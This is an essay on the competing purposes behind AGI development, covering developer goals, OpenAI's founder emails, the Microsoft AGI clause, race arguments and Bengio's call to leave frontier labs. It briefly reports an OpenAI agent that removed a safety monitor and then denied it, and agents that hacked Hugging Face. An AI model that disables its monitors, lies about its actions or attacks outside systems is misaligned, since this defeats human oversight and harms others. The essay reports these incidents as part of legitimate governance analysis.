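# What advanced AI is for: competing purposes and what they mean for governance

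## What it means to ask what advanced AI is for

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and several of them say openly that they intend to build machines that match and then surpass people at nearly all mental work. The people who build, fund and regulate these systems give different reasons for wanting them, including profit, military advantage, cures, knowledge, and fear of what a rival will build if they hold back. Governments are trying to decide how fast the technology should advance and under what rules. It is an open question how far people with different goals can jointly direct its development.

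### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people across most such tasks. Most people who use these terms would accept both definitions but disagree about how to tell when a machine meets them.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it in psychological terms, as AI that at least equals "a well-educated adult" in the range and quality of its thinking. To measure this, the paper divides intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. It bases them on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists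 developed from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what one has learned.

A system that forgets everything between sessions might still do most paid work better than people, in which case it would meet OpenAI's definition but not the other. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately keep the two ideas separate. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered counting as AGI an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, and they respond that a narrow technology like the iPhone can also earn billions. They define superintelligence, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 wording, as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

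There are many other ways to define AGI, and choosing one also means choosing, to some extent, what to value. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from a Chinese business outlet, compares OpenAI's definition with those of the researcher François Chollet, who looks at how efficiently a system learns, and Anthropic, a rival developer, which looks at how much a system speeds up research. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against using humans as the standard at all, because human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. The psychologist Alison Gopnik agrees that general intelligence does not exist, and in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* she called AGI "a very good marketing slogan".

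The people who first used the term also had different purposes. According to Huxiu, the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 to describe a danger, in a little-noticed article on automated military industry and the risks of technology. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, suggested it anew to colleagues who needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities, which they hoped to see built.

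These questions now apply to existing systems. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The model's abilities are impressive but uneven. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Huxiu reports that it can finish jobs lasting several days without help, but also that its span of independent work shrinks from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required reliability rises from 50% to 80%. The same article describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell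 behind on the rent, approved staff leave blindly and lost $62,000 in four months. In November an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes a mathematical world in disarray.

When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied, according to Huxiu, that the word no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept about mission or spirit. The contract had once given AGI a legal consequence, but a fixed term has since replaced that clause. So OpenAI, at least, now treats AGI less as a threshold and more as something like a purpose.

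### Three questions in one

The question of what AI is for can mean several things, as it can for a railway. It could be about the rules the driver follows, the company's reasons for running the trains, or what the public wants from the railway, such as keeping remote towns alive. Those public wishes may appear in neither the driver's rulebook nor the company's accounts.

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces a new version, released on 29 October 2026, which is now organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports how the company explains each one. Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Harm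 minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of foreseeable consequences. Honesty and transparency cover what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. Supporting human agency means leaving people better able to work things out and make their own decisions. Care means considering the situation of anyone whom the model's work touches, and doing that work dependably.

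A chain of command sits under the values and ranks instructions from OpenAI, from the businesses and programmers who build on its models, and from users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the previous version, illustrates how it works. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, under a hard rule that no user or outside programmer can lift. It should generally agree to insult a user who asks for this for fun, because the policy against abuse is only a default. If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without lecturing them on the ethics of tobacco.

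Few people think that another cigarette company would benefit humanity, which is OpenAI's declared mission. OpenAI sees no contradiction in the tobacco case, because it regards that mission as its own and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argues that a model that obeyed or refused according to its own view of the general good would put the company in the position of judging morality for everyone. The October text keeps this position. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, quotes a passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* warning that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. Mowshowitz also complains that OpenAI downgraded two former sections, "love humanity" and "be curious", as though they were matters of style. OpenAI could make that edit without changing its mission, so the company's mission is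 separate from what it asks of its models.

Instructions do not guarantee behaviour, either. In OpenAI's own tests of earlier models, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company concedes its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. Constantin adds that a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

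Someone who asks what AI is for and is told "to be helpful, honest and careful" learns how a company wants its product to act. Why the company makes the product and whether anyone else should want it made are separate questions, and those are the ones that matter for governance.

An organisation's purpose here means the end that it says or shows advanced AI should exist to serve. It may have several at once. On 30 November 2026 Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they look at AI development through three "overlapping lenses": commercial, national and human. They value commercial competition because it drives progress and gives people choice, observe that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, and want AI to "maximize human empowerment". These aims can conflict. A government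 that wants the strongest possible system for its own security may not want ordinary people everywhere to have the same power.

It is harder to determine what a society wants, because its parliament, opinion polls and shopping habits may each suggest a different answer. Altman and Brockman call for "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build", but it is not obvious whether "we" means the staff of one company, the citizens of one country, or everybody.

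### Goals, motives and effects

A *stated goal* is a purpose an organisation declares publicly. A *motive* is its actual reason for acting, which may match the stated goal fully, partly or hardly at all. An *effect* is what happens as a result, whether or not anyone wanted it. Huxiu cites a finding that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below the expected level. No developer lists this as a goal, and it need not be anyone's motive, but it may be the most important fact about the technology for a 23-year-old looking for work.

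Motives are hard to infer because most actions fit more than one. On the same day as Altman's essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Landymore notes that Amodei described the delay as proactive, not as a response to a particular incident. A company that cared most about safety would do this, but so might one that cared most about money, since the weights are among the most valuable things it owns. The two motives can be told apart only when a safety measure is expensive and protects nothing the company could sell.

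Purposes can also be divided into ends, which people want for their own sake, and means, which they want for what they bring. Profit can be either. An investor may back an AI company to get rich and care little what it makes, whereas OpenAI's Charter treats money as a means, since the company expects to need "substantial resources" to carry out its mission. AGI can also be either. One researcher may want the achievement of building a mind, while another may want AGI only as a tool for curing Alzheimer's disease and would be just as happy with a better tool. One rough test of whether someone wants AGI as a means is whether they would be content if somebody else built it first. OpenAI passes on paper, since it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to reach the same outcome.

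People with very different ends often need the same means. A company that wants to cure disease, a company that wants to enrich its shareholders and a ministry that wants better weapons all need chips, electricity and scarce engineers, and they need them soon. From outside, they may look much alike for years. Their differences show when acquiring these resources starts to conflict with the purpose they were meant to serve, or when there are gains to distribute.

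### Directions and limits

People who talk about "steering" AI tend to run together two activities that call for different amounts of agreement.

*Direction-setting* means deciding together which kinds of AI to build, how fast and for what ends. A country would be setting a direction if, for example, it decided that AI should specialise instead of imitating the breadth of the human mind, and put its research money and computing power into systems for medicine and materials but not into general ones. Its citizens would have to settle, at least roughly, what they wanted AI to do for them, and those who had hoped for something else would lose out.

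*Limit-setting* means agreeing on what nobody may do, or what precautions are due, without agreeing on what AI is for. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's essay, in which OpenAI proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. OpenAI derives both principles from its belief in human empowerment, but people can accept them without sharing that belief. A general who wants AI for national defence and a scientist who wants it for physics could both accept them if each fears losing control of AI.

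Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thinks the proposal amounts to "no limits" in fancy language. He has a point, because Altman expects the limits to rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow, so much depends on who judges that confidence. But a rule that makes developers wait until they can show safeguards is still a limit if someone enforces it.

Setting limits on AI is not entirely separate from choosing its purpose, because limits can favour some ends over others without mentioning any. For example, a cap on how far machines may surpass people would hinder someone whose whole purpose is to create the greatest intelligence possible much more than someone who wants better medicines soon. Even so, it seems much easier to get people to agree that something is too dangerous than to get them to agree on what would be best.

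One dispute is over whether people share a purpose for AI at all. Optimists hold that nearly everyone wants AI to benefit humanity and that the disagreements are about how to achieve this, while sceptics think people mean incompatible things by "benefit humanity".

The other dispute is over whether governance needs a shared purpose. Some people think a society cannot guide a technology's development until it has agreed on its goals. Others expect people with opposing goals to agree on rules anyway, each for their own reasons. A third group would let individual users choose their own purposes, with no common direction. A fourth thinks purposes are irrelevant because competition pushes every developer the same way, whatever it wants. The theory of collective choice also gives a reason to doubt that a shared purpose can be found, since there might be no fair and consistent way to combine everyone's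 wishes even if they were known.

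## The goals that developers give for building AGI

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

Developers were giving reasons for wanting AGI long before any of them came close to building it. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group that studies threats to civilisation, worked on two surveys of who was developing AGI, where, and to what end. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 projects. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched more widely, including in a database of start-ups and on the code-sharing site GitHub, and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

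The survey sorted the goals it found in papers, project websites and press articles into six kinds. A humanitarian goal meant building AGI to benefit humanity as a whole, for instance by ending poverty or disease. An intellectualist goal meant building it for knowledge or for the achievement itself. The other four were profit for the builders, the welfare of animals, the health of ecosystems, and transhumanism, meaning the good of advanced biological or mechanical beings, perhaps including the AGI itself. A project could have several goals, or none on record.

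They counted a goal only if the project or a member of its team stated it outright, and ignored the surrounding context and anything a parent company said. So a start-up selling its AGI to businesses did not count as seeking profit unless somebody there wrote that making money was the aim.

| Stated goal | 45 projects from the 2017 survey | 70 projects active in 2017, with the wider search | 72 projects active in 2020 |
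| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None found | 10 | 17 | 18 |

Only three of the 72 projects in 2020 gave profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. Three other companies explicitly rejected profit. No project gave military advantage as its goal. Nine had military connections, but these were mostly academic groups with research grants, and eight stated intellectualist goals.

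Humanitarian goals were already more common than intellectualist ones in 2017 if we include the start-ups that the first survey missed. Most of the apparent shift toward humanitarian goals between the two surveys therefore comes from a more complete search.

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that projects shared a "loose consensus" to aim for some combination of benefiting humanity (humanitarian goals) and advancing knowledge (intellectualist goals). The consensus was loose partly because different projects tended to hold each goal. Of the 45 corporate projects, 26 stated humanitarian goals, while 12 of the 15 academic projects stated intellectualist ones. Twenty projects gave only humanitarian goals and eleven gave only intellectualist ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues still found the consensus somewhat reassuring, because developers with similar goals have less reason to race each other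 and more reason to cooperate on safety.

The surveys are good evidence of what developers thought worth saying in public but much weaker evidence of why they were doing the work, which limits how reassuring the results are. Fitzgerald and colleagues say that their coding probably understates profit. Several companies talked about marketing AGI as a product without calling profit a goal, and they may have wanted the money for its own sake or as a means to something else. The humanitarian figure is probably too high, since any developer can easily say that its work will help humanity. Some goals were also hard to classify. DeepMind, for example, listed climate change among its important applications, and the surveyors counted this as humanitarian because the company spoke of helping humanity, but it might have been thinking of nature too.

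The field has changed a great deal since the 2020 survey. The four largest projects then were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic efforts to simulate the brain, and a project counted as large if it had about 50 full-time staff. Anthropic and xAI did not exist. The survey found no AGI work at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive now speaks publicly of getting closer to AGI. Deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, was too large a field to cover, so the survey left out most work on it unless the group said it was trying to build AGI. The survey also found only hints that long-term AGI research could earn money in the short term. Developers now have large revenues to protect, which makes the gap between their stated goals and their actual motives more important than it was in 2020.

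### Benefit, empowerment and understanding

Developers still usually say that they are building AGI to benefit people. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. He describes a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", largely because people with cheap and powerful AI will make scientific discoveries and find new ways to create value. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that his company wants to build general intelligence, release it as open source and make it widely available "so everyone can benefit". Aguirre quotes him in *Who's Involved?*, in a list of companies that had said by about early 2025 that they intended to build AGI. Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped to start in 2024, is named after its goal. These statements are less specific about the benefits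 than about who should receive them.

OpenAI's early correspondence shows that such statements can help with recruitment. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages between its founders, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In December 2015, while the two were drafting OpenAI's launch announcement, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In the draft, they promised to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, free of any duty to make money. They admitted that the pay would be low, but hoped that the goal would matter more to the best people in the field. A few weeks later, Ilya Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now, "for recruitment purposes".

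The founders may still have been sincere, since people who believe in a mission naturally recruit with it. But a company that is short of money and needs scarce researchers has a good reason to announce a humanitarian goal whether or not it has one. A university laboratory has less reason to do so, which may be part of why the surveyors found humanitarian goals mostly at companies.

Individual empowerment is a different goal from benefiting people, although developers often state the two together. Empowering people means letting them decide what is good for them, which someone who wants to benefit them may not do. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that their mission be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was also the safest arrangement. *Our principles* keeps this aim and says that OpenAI wants to put general AI in the hands of as many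 people as possible and give them wide freedom in how they use it.

The June 2015 email also shows how easily the goal of empowering people turns back into pursuing someone's idea of what is good. Altman suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that required when it was not obvious, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. He now writes that democratic processes, and not only AI companies, should settle the key decisions about AI. He also says that OpenAI might at times have to give up some empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the dangers of AI.

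Musk gave xAI, the company he founded in 2023, an intellectualist goal. Aguirre quotes him as saying that it would build a good AGI with the purpose of "just trying to understand the universe". Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wants to "explore the essence of AGI". Both goals are intellectualist in the survey's sense, but Musk describes AGI as a tool for understanding other things, while Liang describes it as the thing to be understood. Musk could therefore, in principle, be satisfied if someone else built AGI and let him ask it questions, but Liang's goal is harder to hand over to a competitor. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that when Google bought the company, the two agreed that it would continue researching general AI. That is a commitment to build general AI, but it does not by itself specify a purpose for it.

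Some of the richest people in the world now give curiosity as their reason for building AGI, so the old division between universities that want knowledge and companies that want to help people no longer holds.

### Profit and the AGI clause

None of these developers names profit as the reason to build AGI, but it comes up more often in what they write to each other. In 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over whether to turn it into a for-profit company and who would control it. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a message from that September in which Sutskever and Greg Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They said they had not objected sooner to the control Musk was asking for because they thought their shares were good enough, "so why worry?"

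Motives are rarely visible this directly, and a survey of public statements would have missed this one. The founders described it as a failing, however, and they also needed money for the work itself, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI was about money all along. Two months earlier, Sutskever had estimated that AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware, far more than they expected to raise in donations.

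Microsoft supplied much of the money, and its contract with OpenAI contained the best-known clause linking AGI to profit. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over seven years. In 2019 OpenAI said it would cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In effect, investors could profit from the technology OpenAI developed before AGI, while AGI itself was reserved for humanity's benefit.

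OpenAI and Microsoft had to agree on when AGI had arrived for their arrangement to work. The economic definition in OpenAI's Charter is a reasonable description but a poor test for a contract worth billions. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that their 2023 agreement had used a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion. Neither company had published the agreement, so the figure rests on that report, which drew on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

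In October 2025, the companies revised the process so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026, the day after Altman published his principles, OpenAI (2026) announced another revision. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and it is hard to read it any other way.

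OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and the $100 billion threshold marked the point at which its systems could pay them in full. People sometimes cite the threshold as proof that AGI, to OpenAI, just means money. It can be read more charitably as a payment schedule, under which the mission would take over once investors had been paid, and profit came first only in time. Even so, the threshold would have given odd results. An AI that could cure most diseases but earned little would not have counted as AGI, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to it.

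The clause is weak evidence about what Microsoft wants AGI for. It shows that Microsoft did not want to lose access to the technology when it became most valuable, which would be true of almost any investor. The 2026 version is better evidence about OpenAI. Previously, the clause reserved AGI for OpenAI's mission at an investor's expense, so reaching the company's stated goal would have had a large commercial consequence. The 2026 version removed that reservation.

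### Fear of what others will build

The reason OpenAI's founders gave each other at the start was that somebody else would build AGI first. This fear is an unusual purpose because it can lead people to build AGI even if they would be happy for nobody to build it. The surveyors had no category for it, and they might not have noticed it from public statements anyway. It also takes several forms, which call for different remedies.

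One reason developers give for building AGI is fear that a rival company will build it first. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

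OpenAI's founders worried about one person or company having too much power, and they soon began to worry about each other. In the same September 2017 message in which they admitted to thinking about money, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They agreed with him that Hassabis might create one, but they thought it was a bad idea to accept the terms Musk was asking for, because those terms would let him become a dictator too if he chose. Musk replied that he had had enough, and left the board the following February. Five years later he started xAI. OpenAI published these messages while Musk was suing it and presumably chose ones that suited its case, though the meaning of the emails is clear.

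Fear of a rival state appears in the same correspondence. In July 2017 Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI stop being a non-profit at the end of the year, become a for-profit company that also made hardware, and at some unknown date become a government project.

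Musk's worry here was theft, which a developer can address by guarding its secrets or perhaps by building less that is worth stealing, whereas a developer who fears being overtaken has reason to build faster. At the time there was little sign of China overtaking anyone in AGI. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues still found only five projects based in China against 32 in the United States, and American institutions or researchers were involved in six of the nine projects with any Chinese presence. They called the relationship between the two countries more cooperative than competitive. The fear of being overtaken was influencing decisions well before the evidence for it was strong, though these findings should not be applied to 2026, when China has several strong developers.

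Some developers also fear careless builders, who mean no harm but take too few precautions. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. Anthropic cites this fear as a reason it exists. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the likely effect of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and says that the company's founders "aren't confident it will go well". It argues that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that competition might lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy ones.

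Anthropic argues that people who believe this still have to build such systems, because safety research needs access to the most capable models. Some serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to test whether the methods still work as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the evidence needed to persuade everyone else will probably have to come from large models too. The company therefore needs to be near the front of the field, which means it needs to sell products and raise money like its competitors.

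Anthropic admits that this is a difficult trade-off. Research done for safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic says, for example, that it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and began to deploy Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. It also says that if safety turned out to be essentially impossible, its role would be to sound the alarm and help direct the world's efforts towards preventing dangerous AI.

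These fears differ in what would allow a developer to stop racing. A developer who fears a careless competitor should be satisfied if every competitor has to take proper precautions. One who fears that a single company will control AGI needs some assurance about who controls it, even if that company is careful. One who fears a foreign government would get little reassurance from rules that apply only at home. A company that says it is racing out of fear should be able to say which assurance it needs, and its support for rules that would provide it is a fair test of its sincerity.

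### "It will be built anyway, so better by us"

All three fears support the same argument for joining in. It has at least four premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not we do.
2. How well it goes depends a good deal on who builds it, or on who is among the leaders.
3. We would handle it better than the people who would otherwise be in our place.
4. By joining in we do less harm, for example by speeding everyone up, than we do good by handling it better.

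If all of these are true, then we should build it. Altman's email of May 2015 includes roughly the first three but leaves out the harm that a new competitor might do. Anthropic's account includes all four and adds that safety research requires frontier models. A later passage from Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. kouteiheika, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, quotes the passage to mock it, asking what is so safe about working with the military and predicting that the rich will keep the technology for themselves. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still make this objection to Anthropic's claim to be better than other developers.

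The premise that AGI is coming anyway is the one people most often treat as fact. Suppose that three companies are building AGI, and that each would stop if it could be sure the other two would. Each sees the others hiring researchers and building data centres, and concludes that AGI is coming regardless. Each company's decision to build is therefore part of the evidence on which the other two base theirs. Each is right that AGI would still be built if it alone stopped, but the three could prevent that by stopping together.

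Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer the transition to powerful AI to take centuries rather than years or decades, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated, not the ones it hoped for. This position is reasonable for one company but less reasonable when applied to the whole industry, because the outcomes Anthropic anticipated depended partly on what it and similar companies were about to do.

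Fear of rivals does not fully explain why developers build AGI, however. If even one capable developer wants AGI for its own reasons, the others are right that it will be built anyway. DeepMind was already pursuing general AI when Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so fear of OpenAI cannot have been the reason. Liang would presumably still be curious about AGI if every American company closed. Fear probably explains how many developers there are and how fast they go better than it explains why anyone started. But speed is a large part of what people are worried about. Even if AGI will be built anyway, the date is not fixed, and ten more years to prepare could matter more than which company finishes first.

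The claim to be better is also weakened by how many developers make it. Several of them could be better than some reckless outsider, but they cannot each be better than all the others, and OpenAI's founders were comparing themselves with DeepMind, one of the more safety-conscious developers. Good intentions also don't guarantee better conduct once a company is in the race. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's, in which hundreds of agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but Benton thought this was partly luck. If he is right, careful developers overestimate how much better they are than the companies that would take their place.

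OpenAI's early emails give a small example of the harm a new competitor can do by intensifying the race to build AGI. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff enormous counteroffers. OpenAI responded by adding $100,000 to each founding member's salary of $175,000. Within three months Musk was urging his colleagues to pay whatever it took, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". By December 2018 he was telling them to raise billions of dollars a year immediately or forget it. The founders had made OpenAI a non-profit partly so that commercial pressure would not decide how AGI turned out, but the need to keep up with Google was already pushing them towards commercial investors.

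None of this refutes the argument. If others are going ahead anyway, it might well be better to have a careful company at the frontier than not. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 suggests that a company can reduce the harm of joining them by staying slightly behind, though it gives something up by doing so. But the argument is a much weaker reason for going faster than for being at the frontier, and it does not support the conclusion that a general halt is impossible.

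### Bengio's call to leave

Individual employees can make the same argument. A safety researcher who has doubts about her company can tell herself that it will build AGI with or without her, and that her replacement might care less. In September 2026, some employees stopped believing this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned and that some important colleagues who had stayed openly backed his warning. Coxon told Time magazine that there was an atmosphere "of almost resignation" among his colleagues, who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible.

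On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and that he could no longer do this after ChatGPT was released. He calls his earlier thinking motivated reasoning.

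Bengio does not condemn people who stay at AI companies, and he grants that they have real reasons, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the two fears he hears most often from the industry. One is that China will be the first to reach recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build better AI systems. The other is each American company's fear that its rivals would not deploy the technology morally. He replies that neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build such AI safely. This undercuts the premise that it matters who wins, since being more responsible than one's rivals makes little difference if nobody can yet build such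 AI safely.

Bengio is open about his own interest in the matter. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. When he said that it lacked time and "people like you", Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. A sceptic might say that LawZero resembles OpenAI in December 2015, which also had no shareholders and was recruiting idealistic researchers to build a safer kind of AI before others built a worse one. Bengio would presumably reply that LawZero is running a different race, to avoid losing control of AI. The comparison is still a reason to watch what happens to LawZero if it succeeds and needs more money.

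Developers' case for safety researchers staying at AI companies is mostly found in what the developers have already said about themselves. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research needs frontier models. If so, a researcher who leaves loses access to the models she needs to study, and a company without such researchers would be less able to put safety findings into its products. Altman says that no AI company can ensure a good future alone, and expects periods in which developers will have to work with governments and each other to solve serious safety problems before going further. Bengio points out that Altman and Amodei gave speeches to the UN Security Council very like his own, and that Altman said "we have a choice in front of us", but he does not think they act as if they believe it.

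Anthropic's recent delay to its next big training run is some evidence on the other side, since a company with nobody left who cared about safety would be less likely to delay. But a pause of some weeks at one company does little to slow the race that worries Bengio. The better objection to his appeal is that one researcher leaving changes very little, because the company can replace her. Like the claim that AGI is coming anyway, this is true of each researcher separately but not of all of them together. A company could not easily replace them all at once, which is presumably why Bengio wrote an open letter.

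## Whether "benefiting humanity" is a shared purpose or a shared phrase

### The case that a shared purpose exists

Hardly anybody who builds or governs AI says that it should benefit only a few people. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations fund for agriculture endorsed a declaration which says that AI's promise is best realised only when "its benefits are shared by humanity" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The endorsers include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Developers use much the same words, and helping humanity was part of the "loose consensus" among AGI projects in 2020. Euronews (2026) compared OpenAI's 2018 and 2026 principles and found that AGI had become less prominent, but that both versions promised to benefit all of humanity.

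Statements of AI principles give more mixed support. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, puts "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" first among its five principles, and the G20 drew its own principles from these, according to *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022). But Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies, and found no principle that appeared in all of them. Sixty called for avoiding harm, but only 41 called for doing good, under headings such as well-being or the common good. Those 41 rarely defined the good, and they named different beneficiaries.

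People might have good reason to share this purpose even if their documents don't always mention it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) begins with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps for difficult births and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers copy it for free. The seat belt has since saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

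Gabriel and Kasirzadeh then give five arguments that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology:

- People often need technology to secure basic human rights such as health and education.
- Sharing it can do a great deal of good at a small cost.
- It is unfair that people's prospects depend so much on where they were born.
- Every invention builds on knowledge and labour from all over the world.
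- The rules of the global economy are unjust, and technology can help to make up for this.

Someone who rejects one of these arguments may still accept another, so people with quite different moral views can reach the same conclusion and share a purpose. But the companies and governments using the phrase may not have adopted it for any of these reasons.

Vague aims can be useful, even though vagueness is the usual complaint about "benefiting humanity." Doctors have no precise definition of health and disagree about how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, but they know that curing a child's infection makes the child healthier. Health works as an aim partly because many cases are this clear, and partly because trials test which treatments work and patients can refuse them. The comparison with medicine therefore supports the case for a shared purpose only if AI has, or could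 have, similarly clear cases, ways to test what helps, and ways for people to refuse it.

### The values inside definitions of AGI

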